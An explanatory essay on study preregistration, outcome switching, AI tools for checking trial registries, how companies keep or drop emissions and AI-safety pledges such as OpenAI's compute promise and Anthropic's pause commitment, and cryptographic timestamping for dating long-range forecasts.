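The largest registry of medical trials is ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US government. Before enrolling patients, researchers are supposed to enter a trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules and outcomes, which are the things they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure. They label the most important outcomes primary and most of the others secondary, and state when they will measure them. Anyone can read the entry. Researchers can keep editing it, but the site stores every earlier version, so a reader can look up the plan as it stood the day before the trial began. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 11 versions per trial in a sample of 150.

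Many psychologists use the Open Science Framework, a general research website that freezes a copy of their study plan when they submit it. Usually nobody reviews the plan. Registered reports are stricter because a journal sends the introduction and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results.

Some researchers register too late. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (2015) examined five psychiatry journals that required authors to register trials before enrolling patients. Of 160 registered trials, researchers registered 61 only after the trials had started, and about half of those were at least a year late.

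### Twenty chances of success

Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 outcomes. By convention, they call a difference between the treated and untreated patients statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With a 5% significance threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome, because half of all false positives make it look harmful instead. Researchers who test 20 independent outcomes and report only the best one could therefore announce a success 40% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰). Naming a single outcome in advance would reduce that chance to 2.5%.

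Real outcomes are not independent, because a group that has fewer heart attacks by luck will probably have fewer deaths too. That lowers the 40%. But researchers can also choose among time points, groups of patients and rules for excluding data, which raises it again.

### Success rates with and without registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. None of the 30 were registered before publication. All 25 later trials were, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which the researchers might have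 presented as the main result if they had not already named a different one.

Registration may not explain the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. They found that researchers compared treatments with placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials.

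Their list of trials raises two further doubts. First, judging by their dates, 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so the researchers could not have registered there beforehand. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Registering midway might still have discouraged a late change of outcome, but it could not have fixed the plan at the start. Second, the early and later trials measured different things. Ten of the 17 early successes used intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, which are harder to prevent. Very large trials seldom succeed in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

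The gap is even wider in psychology. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspiciously high on its own. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would get positive results only 80% of the time, and Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies are notorious for having too little power to detect effects. The 44% is harder to interpret. Registered reports guarantee publication, so they include negative results that might otherwise go unpublished. This would lower the rate of positive results even if researchers never altered their analyses. Researchers may also choose this format for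 hypotheses they doubt, such as the findings of disputed earlier experiments.

Ordinary preregistration, without review or a promise to publish, shows no such effect. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, presented in 2025 by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they reported significant results or in the size of the effects, but the preregistered studies had larger samples.

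In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) suggest that registration reduces false positives only if somebody scrutinises the plans. They studied a registry that Watt helped to set up at the University of Edinburgh for parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan for a hypothesis-testing study, and researchers cannot change or withdraw the plan once testing starts. The registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, while unregistered studies in the same journals supported 95 of 204 (47%).

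Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists think there is nothing to find, so a sound method should produce a low success rate. But the researchers who chose to register may have been more careful to begin with, and 15 of the 53 registered studies that tested hypotheses had not posted results. Even a 16% success rate is well above what chance would produce if psychic abilities do not exist, so registration probably did not remove every source of error.

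### Outcomes switched after registration

Researchers can register one outcome and report another. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial they used a protocol (a full written plan) from before the trial began or, if they found none, the last registry entry from before that point. They did not count a change as an error if the trial's authors declared it.

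Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had discrepancies. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial. The trials had already planned an average of about 14 outcomes, so the 20 in the calculation above is realistic.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed guidelines that tell authors to declare changes to a trial's outcomes. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

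A discrepancy does not prove that anyone hid a bad result. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess motives, and some authors may have had good reasons for a change that they didn't mention. Only 29 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, and a registry entry may omit details that are in an unpublished protocol. An earlier review they cite gives more reason for concern, because in the eight studies that had looked at the effect of switching, it favoured significant results in half the trials. COMPare had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show whether registration made switching less common.

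Registration did let outsiders detect the switches, but checking took between one and seven hours per trial, and few people do this work. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

### Plans too vague to check

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, tried to check 38 plans behind articles that had received a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They had to set aside 11, four because they could not easily tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. In 24 of the remaining 27 studies, the researchers had departed from their plan in at least one way without fully disclosing it.

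Some departures from the plan were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so. Other departures were hard to judge because the same researchers had worded their plan and their article differently. For instance, one document used "located in the US" and the other used "US citizen", which describe overlapping but different groups.

Ying and colleagues found that only 13% of outcomes in trial registries were completely defined before the trial started. In one trial of a treatment for spinal arthritis, researchers planned to count patients with "no radiographic progression" on a named scale, but did not specify how much change would count as progression. A forecast with that wording would leave the judge to choose the threshold after seeing the X-rays.

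Better forms seem to help. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) compared 52 plans written on a form with 26 detailed questions and 53 written mostly as free text. Each plan was scored from 0 to 3 on how well it ruled out 29 choices researchers could otherwise make after seeing the data. For unusual data points, for example, a plan scored 0 if it did not mention them, 2 if it gave an exact rule, and 3 only if it also excluded any other rule.

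Plans written on the detailed form had a median score of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for free-text plans. The best plan scored 1.47. The detailed form helped most where it had a specific question. On the criteria for drawing a conclusion from the results, plans on the detailed form averaged 1.08, compared with 0.17 for free-text plans. The form had no question about statistical software, and hardly anyone named the software they would use. Two people reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

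The form may not fully explain the result, because researchers chose which form to use, and those who chose the detailed one were competing for $1,000 prizes and had to pass a check for completeness. However, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) also found, across 300 studies, that more comprehensive forms typically produced plans that were easier for another researcher to carry out.

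### Comparing plans with results automatically

Language models could do much of the checking that reviewers skip. Ying and colleagues used three OpenAI models to compare the outcomes listed for each trial before it started with those in its latest registry entry, which included the results. The models found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared and 422 of the 431 that researchers had added. This cost $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

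For outcomes present in both versions, the models detected 97% of the changes in definition or completeness, and 95% of the changes they flagged were real. But 84% of these outcomes had changed, so a program that flagged every outcome would have detected all the changes and been right 84% of the time. The human raters who supplied the correct answers saw one model's answers while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

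In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 27,227 drug trials, and it flagged 41% as having changed their primary outcomes after starting. They tested the model on 100 hand-labelled records using the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every change and raises no false alarms. It scored 0.88 for added outcomes, 0.81 for removed ones and 0.67 for modified ones. The 41% is a rough estimate because modifications were the most common change and the one the model detected least well.

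Both projects compared two versions of a registry entry, which have the same layout. A journal article is harder to check because its authors may spread an outcome's definition over several sections and use different words. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested one part of that task in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*. They asked small, freely available models whether a phrase describing a planned outcome matched one describing a reported outcome. "Blood pressure" and "systolic BP" did not count as a match, because the second is narrower. A vote among three models was right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, with an F1 score of 0.78. Answering "no match" every time would have been right on 79%. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained invented material.

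Models can also miss what authors leave out. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well 16 models could judge whether trial reports followed reporting guidelines. The models often labelled missing information "not applicable", especially when it concerned changes to methods or outcomes, so they can overlook a switched outcome. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better on all of them.

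Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a tool that compares a full registration with a full paper. The user chooses which features to compare, and RegCheck shows the matching passages from both documents beside its verdict so the user can check it. RegCheck can also return "insufficient evidence". Cummins and colleagues have not yet published accuracy figures, partly because experts disagree about what counts as a departure from a plan. They intend to test whether RegCheck agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with one another.

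### From studies to AI forecasts

A dated AI forecast could fail in the same ways as a dated study plan. If its wording is vague, or nobody compares it with what happened, the date adds little. A form for long-range forecasts should have a separate question for each decision otherwise left to the judge, including how to treat missing data. If each forecast took as long to check as a trial in COMPare, one person would need between about seven months and four years to check 1,000 of them.

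Preregistration protects against cherry-picking only if the results do not exist yet. A researcher who uses an available language model to analyse data can run it many times and then register the version of the analysis that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not yet been released.

A developer registering a forecast for 2056 can ask its model the same question in 20 ways and file the answer it likes best, even though it cannot look up the outcome. It should therefore register the exact wording, the number of runs and the rule for combining the answers before it runs the model. If it later revises the forecast, it should keep both versions on record, each with its own date, and the judge should score them separately. A forecast revised in 2050 covers only six years, so its accuracy is weak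 evidence of how accurate the original 30-year forecast was.

These forecasts differ from studies mainly in how long they take to resolve. Most studies finish within a few years, while the people who wrote the plan are still available. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the researchers they had checked and changed some verdicts because of the replies. Someone judging a forecast in 2056 may have nobody to ask. ClinicalTrials.gov is only 26 years old, so it has not yet stored any plan for 30 years. It does keep old versions when researchers edit their entries, whereas a company can rewrite or delete a pledge on its own website.

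## Company pledges on emissions and on AI safety

Emissions targets give an idea of how often companies quietly drop a pledge. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. By the companies' own accounts, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets without saying whether they had met them.

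### Targets that disappeared

The data come from CDP, a non-profit that sends companies a yearly questionnaire about climate. Companies with an emissions target report its end year and how much of the target they have completed. Jiang and colleagues kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24%. These pledges were much clearer than most of the old technology forecasts because each had a quantity, a starting point and a date.

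Jiang and colleagues classified each target by the company's last report on it:

- Achieved: the company reported that it had completed the target, in 2020 or earlier.
- Failed: the company was still reporting on the target in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, and had not completed it.
- Disappeared: the company's last report came before 2021 and showed the target incomplete.

A company might have announced a target in 2016, reported progress in 2017 and 2018, and omitted it from 2019 onwards. Jiang and colleagues excluded companies that stopped answering the questionnaire altogether, since a merger or bankruptcy might be the reason. They counted a company among the 320 only if it had no achieved or failed targets. A company that met one target and dropped another therefore counts as a success, so the number that dropped at least one target may be higher than 320.

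Some of the 320 had absolute targets, which limit total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output. Jiang and colleagues calculated from these companies' published emissions that 63.2% would have missed their targets. If the same were true of all 320, about 202 more failures would raise the failure rate from 8% to 28%. This is only a rough estimate, because targets per unit of output may be easier or harder to meet. But counting only the 721 companies that reported a result gives a success rate of 88%.

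Jiang and colleagues think that some companies silently removed targets they expected to miss, but that others replaced theirs with stricter targets for later years. In support of this, the companies whose targets disappeared had cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets, although more of them had been behind schedule in earlier years. Covid-19 explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

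A company that replaces a 2020 emissions target with a stricter one for 2030 may be doing more for the climate, but it also gains ten years before anyone can say it failed. A fair record would keep both targets and show whether the company met each one.

### Rewards for announcing and penalties for failing

Few people learned of the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged this, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". The news media covered three of the failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

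Shares of Kraft Heinz and FedEx did worse than expected, by 5.8% and 4.2% respectively, over about two weeks after news headlines reported their failures. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused any of this. If they did, the companies that admitted failing were penalized more than those that kept quiet.

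Across the whole sample, companies that announced targets gained more favourable media coverage and higher scores from environmental rating agencies. Companies that missed their targets suffered no measurable loss in share price, media coverage, ratings or relations with shareholders, except that the rating firm MSCI gave lower scores to those that missed unambitious targets. With 88 failures in the sample, a small penalty could have gone undetected. Still, a company could expect to gain from announcing a target whether or not it intended to meet it.

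One remedy would be for a pledge to state that it counts as broken unless the company publishes an audited result by a set date. Unlike the health agencies in Rees and Pinker's bet, the company holds the figures and chose to make the promise, so it has little excuse for not publishing.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce emissions results on fixed dates, as they already do for profits, and that outside bodies track the targets. A general duty to disclose environmental data may not be enough. Targets disappeared more often in countries with such a duty, perhaps because dropping a target there did companies less harm than openly missing it.

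### What the law encourages

American law gives companies a reason to hedge. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, investors who sue over a forward-looking statement by a company listed on the stock market will generally lose if any one of these is true:

- the company identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ;
- the statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to a reasonable investor, which is how courts tend to treat vague boasts;
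- the investors cannot prove that the person responsible knew the statement was false or misleading.

The protection covers management's plans and objectives as well as financial projections, and the section creates no duty to update a statement. A company therefore would not breach this section by leaving a 2050 target on its website after its managers had privately given up on it.

However, the law doesn't force companies to be vague, because a precise target with good warnings gets the same protection as a slogan. Specific warnings could even help a later judge, though a general one such as "results may vary" would not. FedEx attributed part of its difficulty to a shortage of low-carbon aviation fuel. If a company named such a risk when it set its target, citing it later would look less like an invented excuse.

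Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has required companies that advertise their future environmental performance to consumers to make clear, public and verifiable commitments. They must also have a detailed and realistic plan, with measurable targets, dates and resources such as a budget. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Without these commitments, plan and checks, printing "Climate neutral by 2040" on a milk carton could now be unlawful.

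Authorities still have to decide case by case whether a claim is likely to affect what an average consumer buys. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) says the rules apply to marketing aimed at consumers but typically not to sustainability reports written for investors. It recommends a check every year or two and lets companies hire private auditors or consultants to do it. Valk (2026), writing for the law firm De Brauw in *EU tightens rules on forward-looking environmental claims*, argues that "limited assurance" might be enough. This is a lighter audit in which the auditor reports only that nothing suggested the figures were wrong.

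The rules have applied for little more than two months, so nobody can yet tell whether they work. The new provision restricts companies that make a claim, but a company could still drop a target years later without having to publish how far it got. The provision also covers only environmental claims, so it would apply to an AI company's advertising about clean electricity for its data centres but not to its promises about safe AI.

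### Scoring AI companies on what they publish

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and research the risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

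The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, and Apple scored 13%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average there was 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points across three indicators and 16 companies, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own publications, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had met the indicator. A zero could mean that the company had done nothing, that it had published nothing, or that the search had missed the document. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could therefore keep its promise to protect model weights, say nothing about how, and score zero. It might have a good reason for not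 publishing the details, since they could help a thief.

A company could also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignored. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform makes child abuse harder to detect.

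The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that made no such products received the points automatically. The average among the seven companies that did make them was 84%.

The vague wording of the commitments made scoring harder. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their safety teams without saying what a team must be able to do. Wang and colleagues had to supply their own test, which was whether a company named such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If both had awarded points at random to 52% of the indicators, they would have agreed about half the time.

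It's also unclear which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any model then in the industry, including GPT-4. The version for companies that joined in September applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model. A small developer that never overtook GPT-4 would have had no obligations under the July wording but could have had some under the September wording. Neither version had an end date, but the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

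Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish a report after six months. They also want companies to explain what they changed because of their commitments. Without that explanation, a high score may only show that a company promised to do what it was already doing.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

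OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem known as superintelligence alignment. The company promised the work a share of its computing power, or compute, which AI researchers need for their experiments. The key sentence promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That looks precise, but much of it is hard to check:

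| Words in the pledge | What they establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "20%" | The share | Whether to measure it in chips, hours of use or money |
| "the compute we've secured to date" | Later purchases don't count | How much OpenAI had in July 2023, and whether that included chips on order |
| "over the next four years" | The period ends in July 2027 | How much is due each year |
| "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | The purpose is narrower than AI safety in general | Which projects and teams count |

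In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after it began. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people familiar with the team's work. All said that the team never received close to 20%, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

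One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking the literal terms of its pledge.

Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators then asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research or, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment and that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company. NDTV quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the pledge as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

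OpenAI's reply has some support in the original announcement, where the company said it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI also described the new team's work there as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. If those efforts also count towards the 20%, the pledge requires much less new work. OpenAI did not present this as a revision, so it gave no reason for one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did describe a change of emphasis after Leike left, towards rigorous testing of the models the company was developing.

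The phrase "secured to date" is easy to forget, and forgetting it could change whether someone thinks OpenAI kept its pledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and used 1,000 units in 2026. Using 2% of the 2026 total for alignment would provide the 20 units OpenAI had promised. Someone who remembered the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power would have expected 200 units.

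The same problem affects reports of what the team received. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a second-hand summary of a magazine investigation, reports that the team received between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That would be a very small share, but a judge would need to know what it is a percentage of to compare it with the pledge.

The four years end in July 2027. For an outsider to judge then whether OpenAI kept its pledge, the company would have to publish its total computing resources for July 2023 and the amount it has since used for alignment. It could have avoided this by giving an auditor the 2023 total, a list of qualifying projects and a minimum for each year. The auditor could then have published only the percentage completed, keeping the size of OpenAI's computing resources secret.

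In the announcement, OpenAI also set a goal of solving the main technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. OpenAI called the goal ambitious and warned that it might not succeed, so missing it would not break a promise. According to a footnote, the solution should convince researchers in machine learning and safety. This rough test is more than many research goals include, but it doesn't specify how many researchers must be convinced or who would ask them.

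### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safety measures each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaces its safety procedures.

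The words "pause training" made part of this pledge testable, because a company is either training a more powerful model or it isn't. The condition was harder to test, since a judge would have to know what Anthropic's models could do, which safety measures were "necessary" and whether the company had them. Most of that information came from inside Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily observe training either, so they might not be able to tell a pause from an ordinary gap between releases.

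On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. It gave several reasons:

- If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe, according to the announcement quoted by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.
- The industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for, Shapero also reports.
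- Competition had increased and effective regulation was missing, as the company told Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

An executive made a similar point to TIME, which Semafor quotes, about the futility of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by a careful company could leave AI development to careless ones. But a commitment to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and strong competition is the most obvious one. If Anthropic thought in 2023 that its commitment depended on what rivals did, it could have made that a condition, and readers would have known that it was promising to pause only if others did too. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses the issue in an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

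People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its promise or revised it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. But the original policy committed Anthropic to updating it regularly, so readers had some warning that its terms could change.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on what happened before February 2026. If its models had already outpaced its safety procedures and it kept training, it broke the promise. If they had not, the company withdrew the promise before the condition for pausing arose. A record of pledges should therefore list withdrawn promises separately, with the date and reason for each. Counting them as kept would be too generous, and counting them all as broken would hide the difference between ignoring a rule and openly dropping it.

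Anthropic announced the change, unlike the companies whose emissions targets vanished. It keeps a public list of dated versions, much like the change log of a trial registry. The list includes marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, so readers have to compare two long documents to see how the commitment to pause disappeared. Because the list is on the company's own website, somebody else would have to keep copies for it to be reliable evidence in 2056.

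Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. Outsiders can easily check whether a report has appeared, but they will find it harder to judge whether it is accurate or whether it led the company to do anything it would otherwise have avoided.

Anthropic's policy has a section on publishing and redacting the risk reports, so readers may not see all the evidence behind them. A technical detail worth hiding from competitors in 2026 will probably be of little use to them in 2046. A company that redacts a report could therefore deposit the full version with an archive and set a date for its release. Readers would then need a way to check that nobody had changed it in the meantime.

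## Proving when a forecast was written and keeping it readable

A company that deposits an unredacted risk report today for release in 2046 can publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, on the same day. Later readers can use the hash to check whether the report has changed, and publishing it reveals none of the text now. The same method can show that a forecast existed by a certain date.

### A fingerprint in the newspaper

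Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, published a method for dating digital documents in 1991. They wanted to date a document's contents rather than the disk holding it, because people can alter a file without leaving a trace on the disk. They first considered a "digital safety deposit box", a service that would keep a dated copy of every document. But customers would have to reveal confidential documents to the service and trust it not to lose files or change dates. In the method Haber and Stornetta proposed instead, customers send only a hash of each document.

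A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so even a change of one capital letter is obvious. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing. Anyone who publishes a file's hash must therefore already have the file. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) states that a hash "must follow its associated document in time".

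That 1992 paper also showed how to date many files with one published hash by joining their hashes in a tree. Suppose four people write forecasts A, B, C and D in the same week.

1. Each person hashes their own file and sends the result (a, b, c or d) to a timestamping service.
2. The service joins a and b end to end and hashes the result, which gives ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab and cd and hashes them again. The result is the root of the tree.
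4. It publishes the root somewhere that many people will keep a copy.

Whoever wrote C keeps the file, the hashes d and ab, and a note of whether each hash goes on the left or the right. A reader in 2056 hashes the file to get c, joins it to d and hashes again to get cd, then joins ab to cd and hashes the result. If this final hash matches the root published in 2026, the file existed by then and not one character has changed since. Each level of the tree doubles the number of files it covers, so someone with one file among a million needs to keep only 20 hashes besides the file.

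Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, has sold a timestamping service since 1995. Each week it built a hash tree and printed the root hash as an advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times*, according to BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with that week's hash circled in red.

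A newspaper is a good place to publish a hash because libraries all over the world keep copies. The legal blog Letters Blogatory points out that altering those copies would be much harder than hacking a website, although this helps only readers who check a library copy. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* calls the link to the newspaper "indisputable proof" that a file existed before publication. That is nearly right if the hash function is sound, but the newspaper establishes only the week, and a reader has to trust Surety's clock for the exact minute.

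For a 30-year forecast, it will seldom matter if the date of writing is uncertain by a week. Tetlock's 1988 forecasts are dated only by year, so knowing the date to within a week would have been a great improvement.

### Signed timestamps and public ledgers

Most digital timestamps today come from an authority that signs them. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, a user sends a hash to the authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and sends them back. Only the holder of a secret key should be able to compute the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Another organisation issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to the authority.

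A timestamping authority can timestamp a forecast in about a second, and European Union law presumes that timestamps from approved authorities are accurate. But readers must trust the authority not to sign false dates and to protect its secret key. A thief who obtained the key in 2040 could sign a timestamp dated 2026.

OpenTimestamps, a free service launched in 2016, uses Bitcoin's public ledger instead. *Stampery Blockchain Timestamping Architecture (BTA)* (2016) explains that Bitcoin lets people embed a little data in a transaction. OpenTimestamps combines its users' hashes in a tree and embeds the root, a single hash, in one transaction, usually within a few hours. Bitcoin groups transactions into blocks, each containing the hash of the one before, and thousands of computers store copies. To change an old entry, a forger would have to redo the enormous calculations behind that block and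 every later one, then persuade the people who hold the original copies to accept the new version.

| | Signed timestamp (RFC 3161) | Public ledger (OpenTimestamps) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A second or better | A few hours |
| Whom readers must trust | The authority and whoever guards its key | No single organisation |
| What must survive, besides the file and its timestamp | The authority's certificate and any notice that its key was stolen | A copy of Bitcoin's block headers |
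| Main dangers | A stolen key, or a broken signature method or hash function | A broken hash function |

The block headers are short summaries of each block. All of them since 2009 take up less than 100 megabytes, so a library could keep them even if Bitcoin collapsed. OpenTimestamps doesn't need to survive either, provided the user has collected the finished proof. It first returns a provisional proof, which depends on the service's own computers until the user updates it. Updating matters because such services do close. *Two-tier Blockchain Timestamped Notarization with Incremental Security* (Meneghetti, Quintavalle and colleagues, 2019) lists one called BTProof as already unavailable.

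### Guessing a sealed forecast

Most forecasters have no reason to hide a forecast and should publish the text with its hash, since other people may then keep copies. But a forecast that a particular bank will fail could help cause the failure, so its author can publish only the hash at first and release the text later.

Short sealed forecasts are easy to guess. If a file contains only "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches the published hash. A whole-number percentage takes at most 101 attempts to guess. A long paragraph is no safer if its wording is public and only the percentage is secret.

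The forecaster can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. If the number has 128 random binary digits, someone trying to guess the forecast would have 2¹²⁸ numbers to try with each possible answer, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros. The forecaster must store the random number with the text, because nobody can reproduce the hash without it.

The number also has to be unpredictable, and a program that produces random-looking numbers may not be good enough. In the late 1990s the mathematician Jerry Solinas generated the seeds, or starting values, for a widely used set of encryption standards. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that researchers at Anthropic have traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number program that took its starting point from the computer's clock in 1997–98. Two years contain about 63 million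 seconds, so a modern computer can quickly try them all, and it could open a forecast sealed with such a number almost as easily as a bare "yes".

A tree also lets a writer seal only parts of a document. A company can hash each paragraph of a risk report with its own random number, then publish the root and the paragraphs that are safe to release. If it releases a redacted paragraph 20 years later, readers can check that those exact words were in the original.

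### Sealing every possible answer

A forecaster can fake foresight by timestamping every possible forecast and later publishing only the correct one. Ten yes-or-no questions about 2036, for example, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. The forecaster writes each set in a separate file, adds a random number to each and gets a timestamp for every file. In 2036, the forecaster publishes the set that turned out to be right and deletes the other 1,023. Someone tossing coins would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the published file looks like remarkable foresight.

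Another, easier way to cheat is to write just 20 sets of random answers, which gives a 68% chance that at least one set has eight or more correct answers.

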